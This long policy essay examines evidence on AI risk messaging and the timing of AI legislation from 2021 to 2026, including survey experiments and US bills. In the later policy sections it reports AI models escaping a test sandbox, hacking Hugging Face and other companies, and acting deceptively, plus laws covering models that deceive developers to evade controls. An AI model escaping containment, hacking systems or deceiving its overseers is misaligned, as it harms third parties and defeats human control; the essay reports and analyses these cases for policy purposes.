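Some critics think warnings about extinction do damage even if they fail to frighten anyone. They argue that dramatic predictions divert limited attention, research money and legislators' time from people whom AI is already harming, for example through biased decisions or fake pornography. They add that the predictions suit AI companies, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful and rules on imaginary future systems cost less than rules on systems already for sale.

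Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argued in Scientific American in 2023 that policy should rest on sound research and that too much AI research comes from companies or people those companies fund. Their examples include a Microsoft paper that claimed to find signs of general intelligence in GPT-4. A *Nature* editorial made the same broad complaint that year, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes its statement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

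A House of Lords committee also said that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, adds that the focus on extinction reflects the priorities of rich countries. It gives the example of Kenya, where misinformation was doing harm before chatbots existed.

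The claim is true only if talk of extinction causes the neglect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests, more simply, that hype and fear grew together because ChatGPT's success increased both investment in AI and worry about where it would lead. It accepts that some distraction is possible, especially when people talk only about future systems and play down current harms. *Attention on existential risk from AI* argues that the attention probably hasn't taken resources away from present problems.

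Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the claim that concerns ordinary people. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential threat, its present harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would be the same for each topic.

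Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If extinction headlines distract people from present harms, ratings of those harms should fall. The table shows how the headlines changed the ratings.

| What people rated | Scale | First measurement | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
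| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm in both experiments that measured it this way. Most ratings of present harms rose slightly or stayed about the same, but the rating of their impact in May fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That fall just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, which makes a few false positives likely.

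The June experiment had a larger sample and found no fall. Its range of uncertainty runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large fall is unlikely but a small one is possible. The title therefore slightly overstates the results. Hoes and Gilardi conclude more carefully that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction. People rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

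This is also some evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, at least about AI. Worry about extinction didn't noticeably reduce worry about bias or jobs. But participants saw five headlines once and answered soon afterwards, while critics are concerned about years of news coverage.

The experiments also can't show what happens to a research budget or a parliamentary timetable, where giving more to one subject leaves less for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what institutions do. The House of Lords committee was worried about policymakers, so Hoes and Gilardi's results don't answer its concern.

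### Which messages people say would move them

A warning may raise concern without prompting anyone to act. To find out which messages might prompt action, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Two of the team were from the Seismic Foundation, one was from the campaign agency Blue State and one was from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

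Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would make the person most likely, and which least likely, to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly, because they have to pick a worst message each time they pick a best one. A message scores about zero if people pick it as best and worst equally often.

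Jobs came first on average, followed by children, and existential risk came last. Messages about children were the most consistent, with all three doing well. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health did badly largely because of a single message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme scored about zero, so a theme's score can depend a lot on how well its messages are written.

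The method ranks messages against each other, so campaigners can easily overestimate how much the messages differ in effect. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and a message about extinction would persuade 10. If everyone found the jobs message slightly more compelling, they would all choose it, and the extinction message would look useless even though it would win nearly as many signatures. The survey also had no control group that saw no message, so it can't show that any of the 18 messages would increase action.

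Survey participants also didn't have to sign or send anything. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, people cared about jobs but didn't connect them to political action. Jobs, the theme that came first in the survey, may therefore be something people worry about intensely but deal with alone.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction have had modest success, so warnings of catastrophe don't always fail. An attack with an AI-designed weapon could kill millions of people, and it is easier to picture than a system that escapes human control. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which the most compelling story was about one identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. That story was invented, while the others came from news reports. People may take a hypothetical danger seriously if it has an identifiable victim.

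Trippenbach and colleagues give different reasons for the weakness of extinction messages. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that they took these explanations from other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI.

They also have to explain *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they say succeeded in mobilising the public. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is plausible, but it makes unfamiliarity the main obstacle, and a real incident can change that.

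In a British trial with a stronger design, extinction again motivated people least. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who favours campaigning on present harms, describes a March 2026 experiment by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. The lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

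More than a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. That total includes people who had read about other kinds of harm, so it doesn't show how many signed after reading about extinction. The index probably also measures each harm relative to the highest-scoring one, in which case a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act.

The lab had designed the research to help campaigners. Its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between widespread concern and the small number of people who join campaigns. It also lists the risk that messages that work in an experiment will fail outside it. Messages may also not carry over between countries, since jobs ranked first in the American survey, but in Britain they scored little more than half as much as the environment.

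### A talk at Harvard

A longer explanation may persuade people who are unmoved by a single sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at an hour-long event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

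About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies developed it largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the change look larger than it was. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

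The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. In Field's survey of AI experts, a short reading also barely changed opinions. But ten people are too few to establish a pattern, and the Harvard experts may have heard all the arguments before.

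This is weak evidence about the general public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% agreed beforehand that the risk should be a global priority. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they found the talk unconvincing. Without a comparison group, the study can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of social pressure within the audience.

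Soares was the speaker and a co-author of the study, so he had an interest in the result. The survey measured people's opinions that night, not what they did in the following weeks. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson also found that short explanations raised concern and support for regulation, but the pilot had only 100 participants and Wilson advocates such outreach.

### Warnings from executives and a real incident

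Engagious' focus groups suggest that a concrete example can matter more than the fame of the person giving the warning. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to show which parts of a message they liked. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July 2026, they heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

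For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives.

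Engagious calls the effect sizable but can't isolate its cause. The firm didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it also changed other parts of the script. In the new version, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced an argument that AI made people stupid with one that AI was dehumanising. Growing news coverage between the rounds could also have made people more receptive, even if they hadn't heard of this incident.

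Participants' references to science fiction are harder to interpret. After hearing about Hugging Face, they brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Some of Rethink Priorities' dissenters had cited such films as a reason to dismiss the danger. In August, these comparisons seem to have helped people understand the danger, perhaps because they could now connect them to a real event.

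Participants in the first round supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis. In both rounds, conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general. Campaigners for a shutdown rule may therefore not need to convince people that AI could kill everyone. However, people who support a rule without fearing anything in particular are unlikely to change their vote over it.

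### Campaigning on near harms

The message tests have led some people who fear extinction to recommend campaigning on other concerns about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with jobs, children and relationships, build public pressure, and then direct it towards rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They compare this to environmental policy, in which separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into a single political cause. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* offers some support by arguing that one worry about AI usually strengthens another.

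Hoes and Gilardi showed that reading about extinction doesn't reduce concern about present harms. The result is often cited in favour of this strategy, but it doesn't show that people who join a campaign over present harms will go on to support rules against catastrophe, which the strategy depends on. A family that opposes a data centre because of its water use has no further reason to campaign if the company finds another source of water.

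Behaviour outside experiments is hard to compare fairly. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts a London march in February 2026, which drew about 300 people, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching. PauseAI UK, which campaigns on extinction risk, also organised the march jointly with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms. The two groups turned out in equal numbers, so the low turnout is as much evidence about how well present harms draw a crowd as about how well extinction risk does.

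Even a successful campaign could produce rules that don't address the larger danger. Waging Nonviolence (2025) notes that Google workers' protests led the company to leave Project Maven, a military AI programme, but considers such victories scattered and local. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign about chatbots and suicide might end with age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new ability to deal with a catastrophe.

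A law aimed at near-term harms may also help with loss of control, depending on its details. The table compares measures a legislature might adopt in response to the death of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

| Measure | What it would do about chatbots and children | What it would do about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits and parental controls | Keep some children away from the product | Nothing |
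| Safety tests before release | Find chatbots that encourage self-harm | Help if the tests also cover escape and deception |
| Independent audits | Check how a company protects young users | Help if auditors can examine unreleased models |
| Liability for damage | Let families claim compensation | Little, since no company could pay for a catastrophe |

Tests before release can miss a dangerous model, because a company can run it inside its own data centre for months without releasing it. A law about consumer products might never apply to that model. Campaigners would have to insist on wording that covers internal use, which a grieving parent has no special reason to demand.

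Britain's Online Safety Act is the most encouraging precedent in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, her father drew attention to the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. The law that followed went well beyond that case, with duties on platforms, age checks and a regulator that can extend its codes. But each extension concerned products the public uses. The essay concedes that its least proven claim is that such laws overlap with the rules needed for frontier models.

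Some campaigners want to stay focused on present harms. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says in *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* that AI must resonate "as an issue that is affecting people's material lives". For her, those harms are the reason to campaign. An alliance between such campaigners and people who fear extinction can last while both want audits, but it may break up if a company offers compensation for lost jobs in return for lighter rules on its most advanced models.

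Choosing a message because it tested well also invites suspicion. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* claims that warnings of extinction have largely failed, and predicts a flood of messages about warfare and the environment because those alarm people more. Campaigners who really do worry about data centres can answer this criticism well, but those who mention them only to start a conversation about extinction would find it harder, and could lose the trust of people who care about either issue if their motive came out.

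Advocates still use the extinction message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes AI safety groups that sponsor social media posts and work with online personalities such as Hank Green. One eight-week fellowship required creators to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe. ControlAI's success with British parliamentarians shows that a warning about extinction can also persuade legislators, who have staff to examine it and can act without a mass movement. The message that works best with ministers may therefore work poorly with the public.

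Engagious combined the two approaches in a script that began with jobs and children, moved on to Hugging Face, then future catastrophes, and ended with specific rules. Its focus groups responded well, but they didn't show whether the order mattered or whether anyone acted afterwards. In a better test, researchers would randomly assign people to hear about present harms, catastrophe or both, and ask them weeks later to write to a legislator about unreleased models. They could also tell half of each group that companies had already added parental controls, to see how many people still thought the letter was worth writing.

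## Whether public attention decides when governments act

Campaigners test messages because they assume a more attentive public would make governments act sooner. Comparing the dates of past AI laws with the dates when public attention rose gives a rough check on this assumption, since a rise in attention can't have caused a law that came before it.

### Three accounts and what they predict

If voters decide when governments act, binding rules on AI are likely to come only after voters rank it higher among their concerns. Until then, governments are likely to offer little more than speeches and voluntary pledges. But the economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that the public usually loses interest in a problem once people see what they would have to give up to solve it, so voters may no longer care by the time a slow legislature is ready to act.

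Officials might also act without pressure from voters. A ministry or a determined legislator could respond to forecasts by getting a rule passed while few people are watching. If so, binding rules would probably appear even when voters rank AI low among their concerns, and a later government could probably weaken them easily because few voters would notice.

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a third account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He found that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Specialists may spend years refining a proposal that nobody in power wants. A law becomes likely when officials recognise a problem, a proposal is ready, and an election or a change in the national mood makes action attractive. Kingdon called this a policy window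 and thought it usually closes quickly.

A focusing event, such as a major disaster, can create an opportunity to change policy. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied how oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents affected American policy. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, using ideas already in circulation. Hurricanes changed policy less, partly because few organised groups were pressing for prevention.

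Kingdon's account is hard to disprove. Anyone who knows that a law passed can usually find a problem, a proposal and a political opening shortly before it. A fair test has to include openings that didn't lead to a law. It also has to distinguish the public's attention from that of officials, because an event that most voters have never heard of can alarm a committee.

### What governments did from 2021 to 2026

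| Case and date | Public attention | Trigger | Action | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, proposed April 2021, in force August 2024 | Low at first, higher after ChatGPT | The European Commission's own plans, then ChatGPT | Rules for risky uses of AI and for general-purpose models | Binding, but the EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses in 2026 |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Higher than before ChatGPT, still a low priority | ChatGPT and experts' warnings | Developers of the largest models had to report safety tests | Binding until January 2025 |
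| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Higher than before ChatGPT, still a low priority | ChatGPT and experts' warnings | 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration | None |
| US Senate vote, July 2025 | Low | A proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Senators removed the moratorium, 99 to 1 | Created no rule, but left states free to make them |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025), New York's RAISE Act (December 2025), Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Low | State legislators' own bills, in California after the veto of SB 1047 | Safety duties for developers of frontier models | Binding, in New York from January 2027 |
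| Britain, to September 2026 | Wide support for rules, low priority in 2025 | A government promise in 2024 | No frontier AI bill | None |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release, so it didn't need a worried public to get started. But the proposal dealt with uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and contained almost nothing on long-term AI risk. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out. The strictest apply to models that might pose a "systemic risk", which the EU presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. France, Germany and Italy tried late in 2023 to replace these duties with voluntary codes, and largely failed. ChatGPT's sudden arrival therefore changed what the law covered, even though it caused no disaster.

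The Act's high-risk duties, such as those for hiring software, were due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies had complained about the cost, and the technical standards were late. One would expect such a delay when few voters are defending a rule, but the late standards would have been a problem even if voters had been paying close attention. The EU left the separate duties for general-purpose models in place.

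American policy was easier to reverse. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. Days later, at Bletchley Park in England, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that AI could do catastrophic harm, but it did not commit them to any rules. Strong public concern about AI did not push leaders into either step. Even after ChatGPT's release, few Americans in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys named AI as a likely cause of extinction. Donald Trump promised to repeal Biden's order, won the 2024 election and revoked it on his first day in office.

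On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the vote as a defeat for technology companies that wanted a single national standard. The moratorium's opponents included state officials from both parties, child-safety campaigners and musicians worried about cloned voices, so many of them weren't thinking about loss of control, and the result shouldn't be read as a vote on AI safety. The margin also exaggerates the agreement, since two leading Republican senators had settled on a five-year moratorium only two days earlier.

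Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In an executive order, he told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding grants (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, replied that "an executive order can't block states". New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

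The state laws are the best evidence that a legislature can act early on long-term AI risk when the public ranks it low. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, reportable incidents under the California and New York laws include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls. Hardly anyone in Gallup's polls from that period named AI as the country's most important problem. The states were also passing many other AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wants federal law to override state AI laws, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law.

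Public attention may still affect how strong a law is. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required audits and a shutdown capability, but a year later he signed SB 53, which mainly required companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. If few voters are watching, a governor may feel free to accept a modest rule and reject a demanding one. But California is only one case, and Newsom gave other reasons for his veto.

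Britain is the clearest case of favourable political conditions that didn't produce an AI law. The government that took office in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Britons strongly supported more regulation, and so did a sizeable group of parliamentarians. Despite this support, the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed their bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one.

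### The Hugging Face attack and the first bills

The United States had its focusing event in July 2026, when OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased prototype, escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face and other systems. OpenAI was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks and had "intentionally not enabled" some safeguards, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A report covered in AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) put the number of agents involved at nearly 700.

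Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI accepted responsibility five days later. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left them connected to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic later reported a fourth case and that Meta disclosed an incident of its own.

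Congress reacted within days of OpenAI's admission. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models the same day, and two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, under rules due 90 days after the law passed. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

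Rep. Lieu's office presented the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack. But the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The attack began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill's shutdown power might not have applied. An event that draws attention to a problem can persuade legislators to act, but the rule they propose may not cover that event.

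Two days is also very little time to write a bill. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, had been in preparation for weeks. Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had released a 269-page draft of a broader law on 4 June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the draft's provisions on safety plans, outside audits and incident reports, which predate the attack by five weeks. A summary of the FRONTIER Act from Trahan's office has 21 July in its file name, the day OpenAI accepted responsibility, so the sponsors had probably settled most of the bill's contents by then.

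This is close to what Kingdon would expect, with specialists already holding a proposal when a problem suddenly becomes visible. It fits less well with the idea that voters set the pace. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey had already found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But most participants in Engagious' focus groups had still not heard of the Hugging Face incident in August, even though legislators were responding to it.

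Some officials could act without a new law. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that bank regulators began addressing AI-driven cyberattacks months before the White House announced its pact in September. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves. Bank supervisors already had the authority to demand such plans, but no American agency had comparable authority over frontier model developers.

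### The September window

Supporters of a federal law hoped to advance it in September, when Congress would briefly be back at work before the midterm campaign. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to start amending and voting on the FRONTIER Act that month. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, because of the Hugging Face attack, he also wanted to add rules on keeping models inside their test environments.

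Pressure also came from within AI companies. Employees published their "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July, and Amodei called publicly for slower progress on 12 September. Rep. Whitesides's office described a bill to monitor AI systems that improve themselves as a direct response to the employees' letter. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), the Democratic senator Adam Schiff cited both the companies' warnings and agents that had escaped control. He added that he had been hearing warnings of an existential threat "for years".

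By mid-September Congress had dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senators were negotiating another that would give companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A similar provision had already caused trouble for a June draft, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Trade unions and consumer groups objected, and the Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for discussion.

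No frontier AI bill reached a vote in either chamber before the election. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven bills containing most of the rest of the June draft passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was pending in a different committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, and called the process "frustratingly slow".

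In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a visible problem and plenty of proposals but lacked favourable politics. Members were about to leave Washington to campaign, the president opposed new safety rules, and supporters of regulation disagreed about state law. The number of proposals may have made agreement harder, since each sponsor had their own text to defend. Voters' attention was growing, but it didn't overcome any of these obstacles before the election.

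### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House preferred voluntary measures. Trump's executive order of 2 June invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them more widely, and ruled out compulsory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Trump has told federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", so the accord isn't limited to systems more capable than people.

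Each company agreed to four safeguards:

- internal controls to watch what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest

These are sensible measures against the kind of incident that happened in July. But the companies face no penalty for breaking the agreement, which Trump called morally binding, and they don't have to publish their audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't specify a common testing method or a government-appointed auditor. A company can therefore choose its auditor and much of what the auditor looks for.

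On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report would be due around 1 February 2027. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes an interview in which the force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work. He also argued against slowing AI development because rivals would continue.

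The force set dates for the accord when it met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports two deadlines:

- **31 December 2026.** Each company is to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
- **31 January 2027.** Each company is to have minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim to have" its board committee meet to review compliance.

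As of 4 December, the Super Intelligence Force therefore had no legal requirements for developers, only dates that the companies had accepted. The dates are more useful than the original text because an outsider can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But they depend on the administration's continued interest. A company that misses a date risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure, which may matter a good deal to a firm that needs export licences.

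The accord isn't binding, so it doesn't count as early action, but it may affect when binding rules arrive. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and a legislator could use their promises as a first draft, as California did with SB 53. An opponent of legislation could equally argue that Congress should wait to see how the accord works.

### Three bills after the election

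The November elections removed one of the obstacles. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. More than half of voters in the exit poll called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Those measures deal with land, water and electricity rather than loss of control over AI.

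Members of Congress published three substantial proposals on frontier AI within a month. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
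| Stage on 4 December 2026 | Introduced in July, revised after the election | Introduced on 3 December | Draft text released on 2 December |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| AI that helps build its successors | Disclosure and audits | No special rule reported | Possible limits on speed, and required human oversight |
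| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on transparency. In the July version, anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, explains that developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo an annual independent audit. The revised version adds audits for AI that helps build new models.

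Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require a licence for each advanced model before release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice, since officials have already delayed or restricted several models. But a licensing law would apply to every covered company and bind the next president too, unless Congress repealed it.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use would cover dangerous models that a company keeps for its own research, which a pure licensing scheme might miss. The government could also limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues say could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable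 for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it was signed, though the power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately. If a president signed the Act at the end of March 2027, the standards and evaluations would begin around the end of September 2028, and a new president would take office less than four months later. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would also need time to set up a regulator and approve evaluators, whatever start dates they set.

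Time is also the first difficulty for all three bills. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but the next Congress's committees have to start over. Lieu wants Congress to pass his Kill Switch Act before the session ends, while Republicans still control both chambers.

The Democratic majorities will make it easier to schedule a vote but won't be enough to pass a law that Trump opposes. A bill would need all 56 Senate Democrats and four Republicans to reach the usual 60 votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, that would mean 67 senators and 290 representatives, or every Democrat plus 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor in early December, and Obernolte had not signed on to the revised FRONTIER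 Act.

Trump told CBS in November that he didn't mind guardrails, so his approval is possible. He might accept a law that resembled the accord but reject one that let officials slow development.

Supporters also have to settle disputes among themselves. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would reduce their authority. Representative Josh Gottheimer's separate bill would have the National Security Agency review models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence outright. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Casar responded to Amodei's latest proposals by saying laws are better than blog posts.

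Companies want a law on different terms. Anthropic gave Congress a draft under which only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Hugging Face attack did far less damage than that, although a judge could consider what the same model might do next. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, while none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws.

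### Separating the causes

The sponsors' explanations don't show which reason mattered most to them. When they published their outline on 19 November, Jacobs mentioned models that break out of test environments and Americans' concern about AI, and Beyer mentioned recent incidents and experts' warnings. Politicians have good reason to cite all of these, whichever one persuaded them. The incidents, the companies' warnings, growing public attention and the election also influenced each other. The warnings got more coverage because of the incidents, and candidates talked about AI partly because voters had begun to hear about it.

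The contents of the bills suggest that none of them required a rise in public attention. Subramanyam's containment rules came from the Hugging Face attack, and Whitesides' monitoring bill came from the employees' letter. The basic framework of safety plans, audits and incident reports came before both, and the June draft, as DLA Piper describes it, closely resembles the duties that states had already adopted.

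The *FRONTIER Act*'s treatment of state laws is the best evidence that the election mattered. The July version of this bipartisan U.S. House bill would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. The sponsors didn't change that provision before the election, although the attack had already happened and the main disclosures had come out by early August. On 19 November, Trahan published a version that preserves stronger state laws. Democrats no longer needed to offer companies as much in return for Republican votes in the House. Opposition from unions and other Democrats might have produced the same change without the election, but it had existed since June without doing so.

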